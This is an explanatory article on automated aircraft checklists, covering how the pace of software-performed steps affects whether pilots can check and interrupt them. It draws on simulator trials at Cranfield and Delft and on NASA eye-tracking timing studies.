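# Automation pacing and pilot monitoring: why automated checklist steps that run too fast undermine human oversight

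## How cockpit checklists work and what changes when software performs the steps

An automated checklist is software that carries out steps of an aircraft's checklist, such as pulling back a thrust lever or switching off a pump, while a pilot supervises. On today's airliners, computers detect most faults and display the right steps, but the pilots still move the switches. Researchers have now built prototypes in which software moves the switches. The designers of these prototypes have to choose the checklist's pace, which is how long the software waits between actions. The wait must be long enough for the pilot to check each step before the next begins, but not so long that the pilot may sit watching a screen while the aircraft needs flying.

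In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) put pilots in this position in a simulator at Cranfield University in England. In the scenario, an Airbus A330 is cruising near London with one pilot out of action and the other alone at the controls when a warning sounds because the oil in the left engine is too hot. A display lists the steps of the engine shutdown checklist. One line turns white, with a timer beside it. If the pilot does nothing, the software performs that step after five to ten seconds, turns the line green and starts on the next one. The pilot can interrupt at any point. Meanwhile, the pilot also has to manage a descent if one engine cannot hold the altitude, talk to air traffic control, think about where to land, and make sure the software is not about to shut down the healthy engine.

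In an ordinary cockpit a second person would share this work, and the two pilots would settle the speed of the checklist between them.

### Two pilots and a list

An airline crew divides its work between two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft and manages its path. The pilot monitoring watches that path, runs checklists and cross-checks what the other pilot does. The captain and first officer take turns in these roles, but the captain is always in command. Crews used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to promote the present name in 2003 because it describes what the pilot does. Poor monitoring contributed to many accidents, including the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214.

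According to AIN's *SAFO addresses pilot flying and pilot monitoring roles* (2015), the FAA found that operators' manuals often left these roles unclear. The agency advised that a pilot flying who has to turn to a distracting task should first hand over control aloud and hear the other pilot accept it.

Both pilots work from normal and non-normal checklists. The crew uses a normal checklist in a routine phase of flight, such as engine start or landing, to confirm that they have completed the usual steps. A non-normal checklist gives the steps for handling a failure. *The Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (Nicholls and Leathley, 2000), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, notes that a normal checklist should almost by definition have no branches. Non-normal checklists often have them. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System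 & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025), a Delft doctoral thesis, reproduces a Boeing 737 checklist for overheated bleed air, the hot air that the engines supply to the cabin and the anti-ice system. The crew checks a warning light. If it stays on, they switch off an air-conditioning unit and avoid icing conditions. If it goes out, they skip to a later step.

Degani and Wiener could find no earlier research on checklist design when they published *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), now the classic account of how crews use these lists. It describes two methods. With a do-list, a pilot reads each step and then does it. With challenge and response, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to verify what they have done. Challenge and response provides two protections. The crew goes through the steps twice, which Degani and Wiener call set-up redundancy, and the pilots watch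 each other, which is mutual redundancy. A do-list lacks set-up redundancy, so if an interruption makes a pilot skip a line, the omission can easily go unnoticed.

Degani and Wiener dealt only with normal checklists, though their distinction also matters when equipment fails. Crews memorise a few urgent items, but hardly anyone could isolate a leaking hydraulic system from memory. Crews therefore mostly read each step and then do it, which makes the second pilot the main protection against a missed or mistaken step.

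The second pilot also sets the pace. Under 2017 FAA guidance for challenge-and-response checklists, the pilot flying calls for the checklist when the aircraft is in the air. One pilot reads an item aloud, the other verifies it and answers, and the reader moves to the next item. In some versions the reader also looks at the control, or the pilots point at it. The time between items isn't fixed, so an item that needs a long look takes longer, and a pilot who is busy on the radio can wait to answer. If an interruption leaves the crew unsure of their place, under the guidance they start that section again.

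Crews take extra care over critical switches, the controls whose wrong use could do serious or irreversible harm. Boeing marks certain steps "Confirm", meaning both pilots must agree aloud before either acts. Reitsma's examples include the thrust lever, the engine start lever and the switch that disconnects a generator's drive. Some of these switches sit under a guard the pilot must lift, and some have effects that only maintenance staff on the ground can reverse. One pilot in the Cranfield simulator told Saunders and colleagues, "we'd never move a critical switch or a guard switch without confirmation first".

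Real crews do not always live up to this. Degani and Wiener's field study covered 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, about 140 hours of flying, and the crews did not know what the observers were looking for. Several pilots called out a batch of items at once and got a batch of answers back. Some pilots reading the checklist never looked up from the card to check their colleague. Pilots flying often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the call, without looking at the control, especially during the approach to landing, when they were busiest. The study deliberately reports no statistics, so we cannot tell from it how common any of this was, and it is more than thirty years old. It is still a good reason not to compare automated checklists with an ideal crew. Two people can also go too fast, but they can slow down when one of them hasn't finished looking, which a fixed timer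 cannot do.

### What an electronic checklist already does

For decades the checklist was a card or a handbook. An electronic checklist appears on a cockpit display instead. Nicholls and Leathley distinguish stand-alone systems, which respond only to what the crew enters, from sensed systems, which also receive signals from the aircraft or the switches.

Boeing and Airbus both use sensed systems on their modern airliners. In a Boeing such as the 787, an alerting system called EICAS announces the fault and the electronic checklist brings up the matching steps. The Airbus equivalent, ECAM, displays faults in order of priority along with the actions for each. According to Reitsma, the main difference is that Boeing pilots can choose the order in which they complete several checklists, while ECAM offers a single course of action.

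A closed-loop item is a checklist step whose completion the aircraft can sense. When the pilot moves the switch, sensors register the change and the system marks the step as done. An open-loop item is a step whose completion the aircraft cannot sense, so the pilot has to tick it off by hand. The Boeing display shows a grey box in front of these items. There are also some faults that the sensors cannot detect, such as a cracked window. These raise no alert, so the crew has to find the right checklist themselves.

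*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides this work into four stages that designers can automate separately and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. With the hot engine, a sensor reads the oil temperature, a computer compares it with a limit and raises a warning, the display proposes the shutdown steps, and someone moves the lever.

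Reitsma applied the model to current electronic checklists and found heavy automation in the first three stages. Pilots keep some authority over the decision because they can override a step, though airlines generally advise against it. The action is still manual. The pilot moves the switch, and the aircraft uses a sensor to check that it has moved.

That makes closed-loop items the obvious candidates to automate next, because the aircraft can already detect when each one is complete. Reitsma expects automating them to reduce mental and physical effort, shorten the lists on the screen, speed up completion, and end the need to shift attention between the overhead panel and the main displays. That last gain also has a drawback, because a pilot who reaches for a switch has to find it and look at it first, and may then notice that it is the wrong one. When software moves the switch, the pilot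 has to look at it deliberately.

### Why developers want software to act

Some of the reasons for automating checklists would apply even if crews stayed the same size. When an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 in 2010, the damage set off a flood of alerts, and five pilots needed more than 90 minutes to work through them and land. Reitsma also argues that handling a system fault is mostly rule-following. Pilots are not engineers, they have no time to diagnose a complex system in flight, and airlines discourage them from improvising, so they may be more useful planning the rest of the flight. To see how much software could take over, he went through 159 Boeing 737 checklists containing 1,626 items. About 39 per cent looked suitable for automation, which would shorten the average list from 6.5 items to 4. He warns that this does not mean a 39 per cent saving in time, because some items take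 far longer than others.

The stronger commercial incentive is to fly with fewer pilots, which would cut costs and ease pilot shortages. A research report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined a proposal from aircraft manufacturers to leave one pilot in the cockpit for long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. Single-pilot airliners could follow. If something failed while one pilot slept, the pilot on duty would have nobody to read the checklist or confirm a switch until the other woke up and returned to the seat. Simulator research has already found that the workload is too high for pilots flying alone without human or automated help.

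The American military has been working on that kind of help for more than a decade. *Increasing automation in existing aircraft*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the agency's ALIAS programme, which aims to develop a removable kit that adds a high level of automation to an existing aircraft so that it can fly with a smaller crew. The kit is meant to support a whole mission from takeoff to landing, including system failures, and to recall flight procedures quickly. Duke University's *Task Allocation for ALIAS (Automated Labor In-Cockpit Automation System)* describes one version, an "R2D2-style" robotic copilot beside a single human pilot. Duke worked on it with the company Aurora Flight Sciences. Duke's part was to work out which tasks should go to the human and which to the robot, and it listed the sequence and timing of tasks among the constraints.

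Later in the ALIAS program, a Black Hawk helicopter with automation from its manufacturer, Sikorsky, made its first uncrewed flight in February 2022. The flight ran from preflight checks to landing and included responses to simulated failures (Jamison, 2026, *DARPA Transfers Autonomous Black Hawk System to Army for Operational Testing*). In March 2026, the US Army took delivery of a newer Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot and began testing it (DVIDS, 2026, *U.S. Army Takes Major Leap into Future of Aviation*). These flights are good evidence that software can carry out procedures, but they don't show that a pilot on board could follow and check what the software was doing, since the 2022 flight had no pilot on board.

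### Who starts, who sets the speed, who can stop

Pace, also called the step interval, is the time between one automated action and the next. A countdown is a displayed delay before an action, during which the pilot can stop it. If software runs at a slow pace without a countdown, the pilot has plenty of time but doesn't know when the next switch will move.

Discussions of automated checklists tend to conflate three questions: who starts the sequence, who sets its speed, and who can stop it. The answers can vary independently, and the usual ways of grading automation leave out speed. The scale Reitsma used puts his proposed design at a level where the human activates a sequence, the system performs it, and the human can monitor and interrupt it. That level specifies who starts the sequence and who can stop it, but not how fast it runs, so two checklists could both fit the description even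 if one ran twenty times faster than the other.

The two prototypes differ widely in how the automation starts and how fast it runs. At Delft, the pilot pressed a button to start the automation and could stop it at any time, but the software took half a second per switch. Reitsma chose that interval to make sure that each switch was in position and the aircraft's systems had registered the change, so it was based on the equipment's requirements. At Cranfield, the software started on its own and waited five to ten seconds before an action, and the pilot could stop it. Six steps would take three seconds at the Delft speed and between thirty seconds and a minute at the Cranfield speed. The Delft pilot has more control over whether the sequence starts, but much less time once it does. The Delft design limited the danger by not automating any step that needs both pilots' agreement.

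Being allowed to stop a sequence only helps a pilot who can see a reason to stop it in time. The pilot has to notice the step, look at the right place, understand what the software is doing and judge whether it is right. The time this takes is the checking time. If the checking time is two seconds and the software moves a switch every half second, it will have moved four switches before the pilot has judged the first.

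## Two automated checklists tested with pilots

The Cranfield prototype gave pilots a countdown of five to ten seconds to check each switch, but all four who tried it told Saunders and colleagues that it would act before they had taken in what it was going to do and what would follow. The Delft prototype took only half a second per switch, and five of the six pilots who used it gave it eight out of ten. These results don't establish that pilots prefer fast automation, because the two teams asked very different things of their pilots and gave the software control of different switches.

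### A solo pilot and a countdown

Cranfield University developed its simulator with the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which also supported the study and employed one of its authors. The simulator has seven touchscreens and motorised thrust levers that can move by themselves when the software changes the power. Four pilots took part: two military pilots, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. They averaged about 5,500 flying hours, and three had flown Airbus types.

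These pilots helped design the system before they tried it. They worked with the researchers to divide the engine shutdown into tasks for the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the aircraft. They also estimated how long each action should take, and the researchers built the countdowns from those estimates. The countdowns were meant to give a solo pilot about as much time to monitor each step as a two-pilot crew would have, while still shutting the engine down soon enough to save it. The pilots wanted the human to keep decisions with large consequences, such as turning off an engine's master switch, rather than leave them to software alone.

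Each pilot then faced the overheating engine several times, in two situations. In one, the pilot sat at the controls while the software did only part of the checklist. In the other, the pilot was out of the seat, the software ran the whole checklist, and the pilot had to work out what it had done. A recall function could show past actions and when each happened.

Saunders and colleagues also varied how the software signalled its actions, using colours and timers on the display, a voice that read out the actions and the time remaining, and thrust levers that moved. Two of the pilots tried each cue separately, in six scenarios. The other two also tried the cues in combination, for a total of eight scenarios. After every scenario, a researcher interviewed the pilot for about 20 minutes.

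That makes 28 runs, but Saunders and colleagues report only what the pilots said. They don't report how long anyone took to check a step or how many mistakes anyone made.

### Too short and too long

One pilot wanted to follow what the software was doing but complained that "this checklist is moving on regardless", and doubted there was time to see the result of one action before the next began. Another thought slowing the software down would also cause a problem, because during a long delay "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else". A third had a similar experience in the simulator. Reading the display and watching the computer took so much attention that this pilot could no longer act as pilot flying and could easily miss, for example, that the descent had not been armed.

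The same countdown can be too short for a busy pilot and too long for one who is ready, because the timer starts when the software reaches a step, whether or not the pilot is free to look. With a ten-second countdown, a pilot who spends eight seconds answering a controller has two left to check the switch. A pilot who looks straight away might be satisfied after three seconds, but then has to wait seven more to see whether the software acts correctly. A longer countdown would help the first pilot but delay the second. Saunders and colleagues report both effects without separating them. They conclude that the delay was too short for supervision, but they also list the initial delay as a limitation of the study because it gave pilots something unnecessary to watch.

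Some of the objections were more about when the checklist began than about the interval between steps. The pilots agreed that securing the engine could wait. They first wanted to set up the aircraft for the loss of an engine and a generator, and to arrange a descent with air traffic control. One complained of being "deep into a procedure that I might not have started just yet". Another said that the failure was not urgent, since the aircraft had plenty of height and time. One would have overruled the checklist: "I'd rather leave that engine running". Longer gaps between steps would not have satisfied this last pilot, and would only partly have helped the others. The pilots suggested either a much longer delay or a button to start the software when they were ready.

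Not all the pilots wanted to watch every step. One said the software could shut the engine down and report it afterwards, but the same pilot felt uncomfortable because "no one is cross checking". These wishes are hard to satisfy together, because a report after the shutdown spares the pilot from monitoring but comes too late to stop the software from shutting down a healthy engine.

The pilots had supplied the timings themselves. Saunders and colleagues did not test why these turned out too short, but two explanations seem likely. The pilots made their estimates in a workshop, where they had no aircraft to fly. The countdowns were also meant to reflect the work of a two-pilot crew, in which one person can give the checklist nearly full attention, but in the simulator a single pilot did both jobs. A third possibility is that pilots know very well how long it takes to pull back a lever but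 misjudge how long it takes to look up from another task, find the lever and make sure that the software has picked the correct engine. With only four pilots, the trial is too small to establish what the interval should be, but it gives designers good reason not to trust an interval that pilots have only discussed in a workshop.

### Taking over half a checklist

When the pilot was at the controls, the software did its part of the checklist and then left the rest to the pilot, including radio calls, confirmations and the fuel switch. One pilot said, "I'm picking up half a drill now because half a drill is done". Someone who takes over at that point has to find the first unfinished step and judge whether the finished ones are right before carrying on. A crew avoids much of this because the same person reads the checklist from beginning to end.

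The display added to the confusion by using a timer both for steps the software was about to perform and for steps the pilot had to perform. One pilot watched a countdown reach zero, saw nothing happen, and only then thought, "oh, that's for me to do it". The colours also differed from those on an ordinary Airbus display, where blue marks an action for the crew and white marks a remark. On the prototype, white marked the step the software was working on, and amber marked the steps still to come. Three of the four pilots knew Airbus cockpits, so they may have had to ignore the meanings they were used to while the timer ran.

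The pilots could not stop a single step, because any intervention switched the whole system off. A pilot who was unsure about one switch, with two seconds left, would have to either let the action go ahead or give up the software's help to get more time, then finish the entire checklist alone in the middle of an engine failure. One pilot described this as "if I disagreed, I got no control".

The most serious consequence in the simulator was that the aircraft lost height. A twin-engine airliner usually cannot hold its cruising altitude on one engine, so the crew sets the good engine to maximum continuous thrust, the highest power it can sustain, and arranges a descent. The automated sequence shut down the hot engine without first making sure that the good one was at this setting. The pilot set it late, and the aircraft drifted below its assigned altitude before anyone had coordinated the descent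 with air traffic control. In busy airspace, that could bring it into conflict with other traffic.

The timer was only part of the cause. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they started the scenario at an altitude the aircraft could not hold on one engine, and that the pilots had no chance to manage the descent before the checklist began. The episode is still instructive because a pilot could have checked every switch movement against the checklist and found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the pilot had to keep track of the rest of the flight and notice that the checklist was running ahead of it.

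Pilots had mixed opinions of the spoken cues. Several feared that a voice reading out checklist steps would clash with the radio. One liked having a voice but wanted to be able to silence it. Another wanted it to announce what the software was doing instead of reading the text on the display. Saunders and colleagues report that the pilots disliked the narration but conclude from the interviews that it improved situation awareness. They had no separate measure of awareness to confirm this. They suggest that visual cues and moving levers may work best together, but say that the study did not establish this.

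The pilots' backgrounds may have shaped some of these reactions. According to Saunders and colleagues, timer-driven actions are more familiar in military flying, whereas commercial and private pilots learn to assess a problem before they respond. The non-military pilots had more criticisms of the design, but two pilots in each group are too few to show that training made the difference. The interviews are most useful as a list of ways a countdown can go wrong, several of which a study that measured only speed would probably have missed.

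### One button and half a second per switch

The Delft team did measure speed. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) compared their automated checklist with a replica of the Boeing 787's. They recruited 14 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 but excluded one who had not followed the instructions and another whose data were incomplete, which left six in each group. The cockpit combined the systems of a 737, the alerts and checklist display of a 787, and touchscreens in place of most physical switches.

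Every pilot dealt with two failures on a flight from Kazakhstan to Russia. In one, an electrical generator's drive failed and a linked fault cut power to many other systems, which brought up 12 checklists within seconds. In the other, a hydraulic system leaked, which produced only one substantial checklist. The pilots had to complete the checklists, answer radio calls addressed to their flight, and decide where to land. They acted as pilot monitoring, so they did not have to fly the aircraft, and they had no time limit.

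With the automated version, the pilot opened a checklist and pressed a button. The software then worked through the steps it could handle, while a bar showed what fraction it had completed. At the end the bar read "Done". The display left out the automated steps and showed only notes, results and the steps the pilot still had to do. The pilot could see the full list by pressing the checklist's name, which the instructions allowed before and after the automation ran.

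Pilots at Delft were therefore not expected to check each step as it happened. The software took half a second per switch and showed only a progress bar, so they had little chance of keeping up. They could read the list before deciding whether to start the software, and inspect the panel after it finished.

These are the median results for the two groups:

| Measure | Generator failure, manual | Generator failure, automated | Hydraulic leak, manual | Hydraulic leak, automated |
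|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on checklists (seconds) | 729 | 501 | 322 | 187 |
| Total time to complete all checklists (seconds) | 833 | 602 | 349 | 240 |
| Time to choose an airport (seconds) | 475 | 233 | 329 | 158 |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 37.5 | 50 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 18.5 | 15 | 21 | 16.5 |

With the automated version, pilots spent 31.3 per cent less time on checklists in the generator failure and 42.0 per cent less in the hydraulic leak. They also chose an airport in about half the time. Total time, which includes radio calls and thinking about the failure, fell by 27.7 and 31.0 per cent, but these differences were not statistically significant.

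Even the significant results are less certain than they appear. Linskens and colleagues report p-values of 0.033 and 0.046 for checklist time, and 0.046 for decision time in both failures. These values correspond to one-sided tests, which test only for a reduction. Two-sided tests on the same data would give about 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible for checklist time because the team had predicted a reduction. The reductions in checklist time are also large and occur in both failures. They look real, but twelve pilots are too few to estimate their size precisely.

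The pilots who used the manual checklist were also older and more experienced, averaging 44 years of age and 10,150 flying hours, compared with 35 years and 6,800 hours for those who used the automated one. Reitsma suggests in a later chapter of his thesis that experience can slow decisions, because an experienced pilot thinks of more things that could matter. If so, some of the difference in decision time may have come from the pilots' experience rather than the checklist.

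### Where the time savings came from

The half-second pace may not account for all of the savings, because the Delft software also did other things that could save time. It shortened the lists on the display, calculated the landing distance, and handled steps that tell a pilot to wait for a few minutes. Linskens and colleagues noticed that pilots with the automated version often moved on to another checklist during such a wait, whereas pilots with the manual version tended to finish one list before opening the next.

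They also cite an earlier simulator study by Etherington and colleagues, who combined shorter electronic checklists with diagrams of the aircraft's systems. These changes saved 25 per cent of the time for blocked airspeed sensors and 30 per cent for a hydraulic failure, even though pilots still operated the switches themselves. The Delft savings are only a little larger, so much of them may have come from giving pilots less to read.

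A rough calculation also suggests that much of the benefit would survive a slower pace. If the software had waited five seconds per switch instead of half a second, and the pilot had done nothing useful in the meantime, each automated step would have taken 4.5 seconds longer. In the hydraulic leak, the automated group spent 135 seconds less on checklists. It would take 30 automated steps to cancel that saving, and one substantial checklist is unlikely to contain so many. In the generator failure, which involved 12 checklists, the group saved 228 seconds, and it would take about 50 steps to cancel that. The Delft trial is still the best evidence that letting software carry out steps quickly can help a crew, but it does not show that the software has to move on after only half a second per switch.

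Quicker decisions were not necessarily better. In the generator failure, the checklist called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. The nearest airport had only an area navigation approach, which some airlines would not allow after this failure. None of the 12 pilots considered whether the approach was still permitted. Five of the six with the manual checklist diverted to that airport, as did four of the six with the automated one.

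In the hydraulic leak, the nearer airport was again the riskier choice. The crew would have to lower the landing gear by hand and could not raise it again, so if they could not land there, the extra drag would keep them from reaching another airport. Two pilots in each group chose it anyway. The automation seems to have led pilots to the same decisions sooner, including the poor ones. They did not use the minutes they saved to look for what they had missed.

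### What twelve pilots could not show

Linskens and colleagues found no significant difference in situation awareness, and Reitsma takes this as a sign that the automation did no harm. But median awareness ratings were 3.5 points lower with the automated checklist in the generator failure and 4.5 points lower in the hydraulic leak, as one would expect if hidden steps leave pilots less informed.

The statistical test helps explain why such a difference could fail to reach significance. It compares every pilot in one group with every pilot in the other, which gives 36 pairs. To pass the one-sided threshold that the Delft team applied to checklist times, pilots from one group would have to score higher in about 29 pairs. For situation awareness, they did so in about 23. With so few pilots, chance could easily produce a split this uneven. Even if the automation lowered awareness by a full standard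 deviation, which most researchers would call a large effect, a trial of this size would miss it roughly half the time.

Pilots rated their own awareness on a questionnaire after the scenario had ended, but a pilot who never noticed that the software had moved a switch would not know to lower the score. Linskens and colleagues avoided asking questions during the scenario because interruptions would have added to the workload. That choice is reasonable, but it left the trial without a direct test of what the pilots knew while the software was acting.

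The pilots' comments raised a problem that the scores don't capture. Most pilots felt fairly confident that they knew which switches the software had moved, but all of those who used it wanted more feedback about the final result. Linskens and colleagues had kept the display sparse because they assumed pilots would have enough context to follow what was happening, and they accept that the comments are evidence against this. They think better feedback could even save time, because pilots would spend less of it checking the cockpit afterwards for what the automation had done.

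Workload did not differ significantly. The median rating of mental effort was higher with automation in the generator failure and almost the same in the hydraulic leak. Linskens and colleagues argue that the same effort over a shorter period could amount to less work overall. This is possible, but a pilot who has to understand the same problem in two-thirds of the time may not find the work easier.

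Reitsma is inconsistent about workload. In his chapter on the trial, he concludes that automating these tasks can significantly reduce workload without harming situation awareness. The data fit his final discussion better, where he says that the workload pilots experienced did not change significantly and suggests that moving switches was never very demanding mentally.

He then recommends that future research go well beyond the prototype and examine software that starts a sequence by itself and carries it out while the human can neither monitor nor interrupt it. The aim is to free pilots for planning, with better displays of how a failure affects the rest of the flight. He excludes tasks that directly influence the flight path. But the Delft trial gives this proposal little support. The pilots started every sequence themselves and could stop it, and they asked to see more. The experimenters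 also never made the software err, so nobody had to catch a mistake.

A better argument for taking switches away from pilots is that pilots make mistakes with them. In a later experiment for the thesis, 32 airline pilots worked through failures by hand in 128 runs, and Reitsma counted nine errors. Pilots chose the wrong branch of a checklist in four cases and moved the wrong control, such as the left switch instead of the right, in the other five. Software would avoid slips of this kind, but Reitsma adds that the system's designer could then make errors instead. The software would repeat a faulty instruction on every flight that met the same conditions, and the pilot would be the last person able to notice.

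### How much of a checklist software could take over

Reitsma, van Paassen and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Quantifying automatable checklist items on a commercial flightdeck* that software could handle about 39 per cent of checklist items. Of the 636 Boeing 737 items they judged suitable for automation, 411 were actions that software could perform, such as closing a valve. Another 175 were decisions that software could make from sensor data, such as whether a light is still on. The remaining 50 were instructions to wait or to go to another checklist.

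More than a quarter of the automatable items are decisions. For example, in the checklist for a leaking hot-air duct, the next step depends on whether the left overheat light is on, the right one, or both. Software would read the lights, pick the branch and begin to move switches. To supervise this properly, a pilot needs to know which branch the software has taken as well as whether it has moved the switch, because the movement is harder to judge when the display hides the decision.

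Reitsma and colleagues left some items to the pilot even though software could perform them. These include thrust settings, landing gear, flaps, speed brakes and trim, which all affect how the aircraft flies, so a pilot who may have to take over from the autopilot needs to know how they are set. Other items, such as looking at the wing through a window, stayed manual because sensors can't do them. Of the items that would remain on the shortened lists, 55 per cent give information and 45 per cent require the pilot to act.

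In his thesis, Reitsma notes that the time savings in the simulator came close to the 39 per cent estimate, and suggests that counting items is a useful way to predict savings early in design. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the estimate is an average over 159 checklists and the trial covered only two failures. The baselines also differ. The estimate starts from a printed 737 handbook, in which the pilot makes every decision, whereas the manual group in the trial used a replica of the 787 display, which already makes many of those decisions automatically. For that reason, Reitsma and colleagues expected newer aircraft to gain less from further automation.

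### Why the pilots reacted so differently

The rules about which items to automate help explain the contrast between the two trials. The Delft software did not perform any step that needs both pilots' agreement. The Cranfield software moved a thrust lever and could operate an engine master switch, both of which the Delft rules would have left to the pilot. Pilots would usually have time to correct a mistake with a hydraulic pump, but a mistake with the master switch could stop the only healthy engine. That risk probably explains why pilots wanted longer to check actions like operating the master switch, and the fear of shutting down the wrong engine came up throughout the Cranfield interviews.

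The pilots also had different amounts of attention to spare. Each Cranfield pilot worked alone, flying the aircraft, managing a descent and supervising the software, while the Delft pilots only had to monitor and plan. The Delft pilots also chose when each sequence began, so they could finish a radio call first. A pilot who has just read a checklist and pressed a button expects the switches to move, whereas the Cranfield software could start while the pilot was thinking about something else. Pilots may well find a fast sequence they have prepared for easier to accept than a slow one that starts at a bad moment, although neither team tested this.

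Pilots missed confirmation that automated steps had worked with both checklists, although one used an interval of half a second and the other an interval of up to ten seconds. A Cranfield pilot said of the automated actions that there was "no other signal to me that the action has been completed", whereas another pilot would have confirmed the movement aloud. The Delft pilots wanted to know more about what their software had achieved. A longer interval gives a pilot time to look for evidence that a step has worked, but the cockpit still has to provide it.

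Neither team changed the pace while keeping everything else the same. Saunders and colleagues varied the cues, and Linskens and colleagues compared automation with manual work. Neither recorded where the pilots were looking or planted an error to see who would catch it. No published trial of an automated checklist appears to have done any of these things. The closest earlier work is Thomas's *Evaluation of Levels of Automation for Non-Normal Event Resolution* (2011), which varied how much of the response to a failure the software performed, from nothing to everything, and how much a synthetic voice told the pilot about it. Pilots reported less workload when the software did more, and nearly all of them wanted it to perform the tasks. They were evenly divided on whether it should ask permission first. Linskens and colleagues caution that the scenarios were too easy for the differences in workload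 to mean much in practice.

Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues recorded airline pilots' gaze in a study of other cockpit automation, *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*. They found that with more automation, pilots flew more accurately but spent less time looking at important flight instruments. The automation helped to fly the aircraft and did not work through a checklist, so the results can't show whether a pilot looks at a switch before software moves it.

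## How long it takes to check one automated step

No published study appears to have timed a pilot checking a step that software is about to perform. Saunders and colleagues recommend that future studies measure how long pilots need to notice that software is moving a critical switch. For now, the best estimates come from NASA experiments in the 1970s and 1980s that timed pilots as they looked at flight instruments.

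To check a step, the pilot has to notice that the software is about to act, look at the display or switch, read it, compare it with what the checklist calls for, and judge whether the step is right for the situation. Researchers have measured fairly well how long noticing and reading take, but they have timed the comparison only indirectly and have hardly studied how long the judgment takes.

### Noticing and reading

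*Analytical Techniques of Pilot Scanning Behavior and Their Application* (Harris, Glover and Spady, 1986) describes a test at NASA's Langley Research Center in which pilots had to look at a needle whenever a beep sounded and classify its position as up or down. An eye tracker recording 30 times a second showed that their eyes began to move about a third of a second after the beep. A pilot in a real emergency is unlikely to react faster, because these pilots were expecting the beep and knew where to look.

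A pilot who is thinking about something else can take far longer to notice a step. In *Effects of Foveal Information Processing*, a summary of seven years of eye-tracking research at Langley, Harris reports that pilots who have to make a conscious decision tend to stop scanning and stare, usually at the instrument that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank. Some of the less experienced pilots stared for 10 to 15 seconds. With a five-second countdown before each step, software could perform two or three steps in that time. A chime or a moving thrust lever might break the stare sooner.

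The time needed to find and read an instrument is more predictable. Guercio and Haines (1978), in *A Preliminary Study of Head-Up Display Assessment Techniques*, showed 12 airline pilots 50 slides of an instrument panel and 50 of a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's forward view. A prompt specified which value to find, and the clock stopped when the pilot began to say the answer. Average times ranged from 1.5 seconds for airspeed on the head-up display to 2.3 seconds for altitude on the panel, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. For every type of value, the pilots were right at least 92 per cent of the time.

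Harris and colleagues recorded much shorter looks. When pilots were monitoring an instrument without moving the controls, their looks clustered around 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, and few lasted more than a second. Harris and colleagues think the shorter looks were glances that the pilot would not remember, and the longer ones were conscious reading. These results are compatible with the times from the slides, which include finding the instrument and starting to speak. The pilots also saw a new set of readings on every slide, while a pilot in flight already has a good idea of what the altimeter will show.

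A checklist switch probably falls in between. It has only a few positions, so it is easier to read than an altimeter. But the pilot may not have looked at it since before takeoff, and it may be on the overhead panel, which was not part of the slide experiment. About two seconds seems a reasonable guess for a pilot who is already paying attention. Any text the pilot has to read can add to that time. *Visual scan patterns reflect to human computer interactions* (2019), an eye-tracking study, found that a display combining alerts with detailed instructions improved pilots' situation awareness, but pilots spent longer looking at it.

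### Comparing and judging

A pilot who has read a switch position still has to compare it with the one the checklist calls for. The Langley team studied a simple comparison of this kind by adding a movable marker to a compass, which let pilots see how far they were from the heading they wanted instead of having to work it out. The most common length of a look to read the compass fell from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds. The difference is small, but pilots make this comparison all the time, and an unfamiliar one could well take longer.

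Pilots may also keep thinking about a reading after they look away. Their next look at the attitude indicator lasted 0.71 seconds on average after a look at a digital altimeter, compared with 0.60 seconds after a look at an altimeter with a pointer. They said the digital version made them think more about altitude. Timing only the look at the altimeter would miss this extra tenth of a second, and eye tracking could underestimate checking time in the same way.

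If the display doesn't show the step, the pilot has to remember it. In *Design of a Procedure Analysis Tool (PAT)*, Kerkoub, Johnson and colleagues describe software they developed at George Mason University to predict how long cockpit procedures take. To estimate recall times, they read the steps of a cockpit task to five students, waited 50 seconds and asked questions about the task. They fitted the 50 response times with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow answers. On the usual reading of their figures, half of the answers would come within about two seconds, but one in ten would take more than eight.

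Their curve for choosing a button gives an even longer time, with a median of about seven seconds on the same reading. This is the closest available figure for how long judgement takes, but it is weak evidence because choosing a button is a different task from deciding whether software has chosen correctly, and the estimate may come from students rather than pilots.

Judgement also depends on how much the pilot already knows about the state of the aircraft. Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation* that industrial plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who returns to the seat in the middle of a checklist may have only seconds to do the same.

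Designers can't get these times just by asking pilots. Harris warns that pilots can't reliably describe how they scan, because scanning becomes automatic. Some say they never look at the altimeter and read it from the corner of the eye, but they probably do look at it very briefly. This may be another reason the Cranfield countdowns, which came from pilots' own estimates, were too short.

### Fitting the check into the interval

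Let *s* be the checking time, *p* the time needed to press stop, and *d* the step interval. The software announces a step and performs it *d* seconds later. The pilot can check the step and stop it before it happens only if

*s* + *p* ≤ *d*

Kerkoub and colleagues assume that pressing a button takes 0.3 seconds, so *s* matters much more than *p*. The Center for Air Transportation Systems Research, also at George Mason University, similarly compares the time a crew takes to complete a whole procedure with the time available. The time taken varies with the crew's expertise, and the time available varies with conditions.

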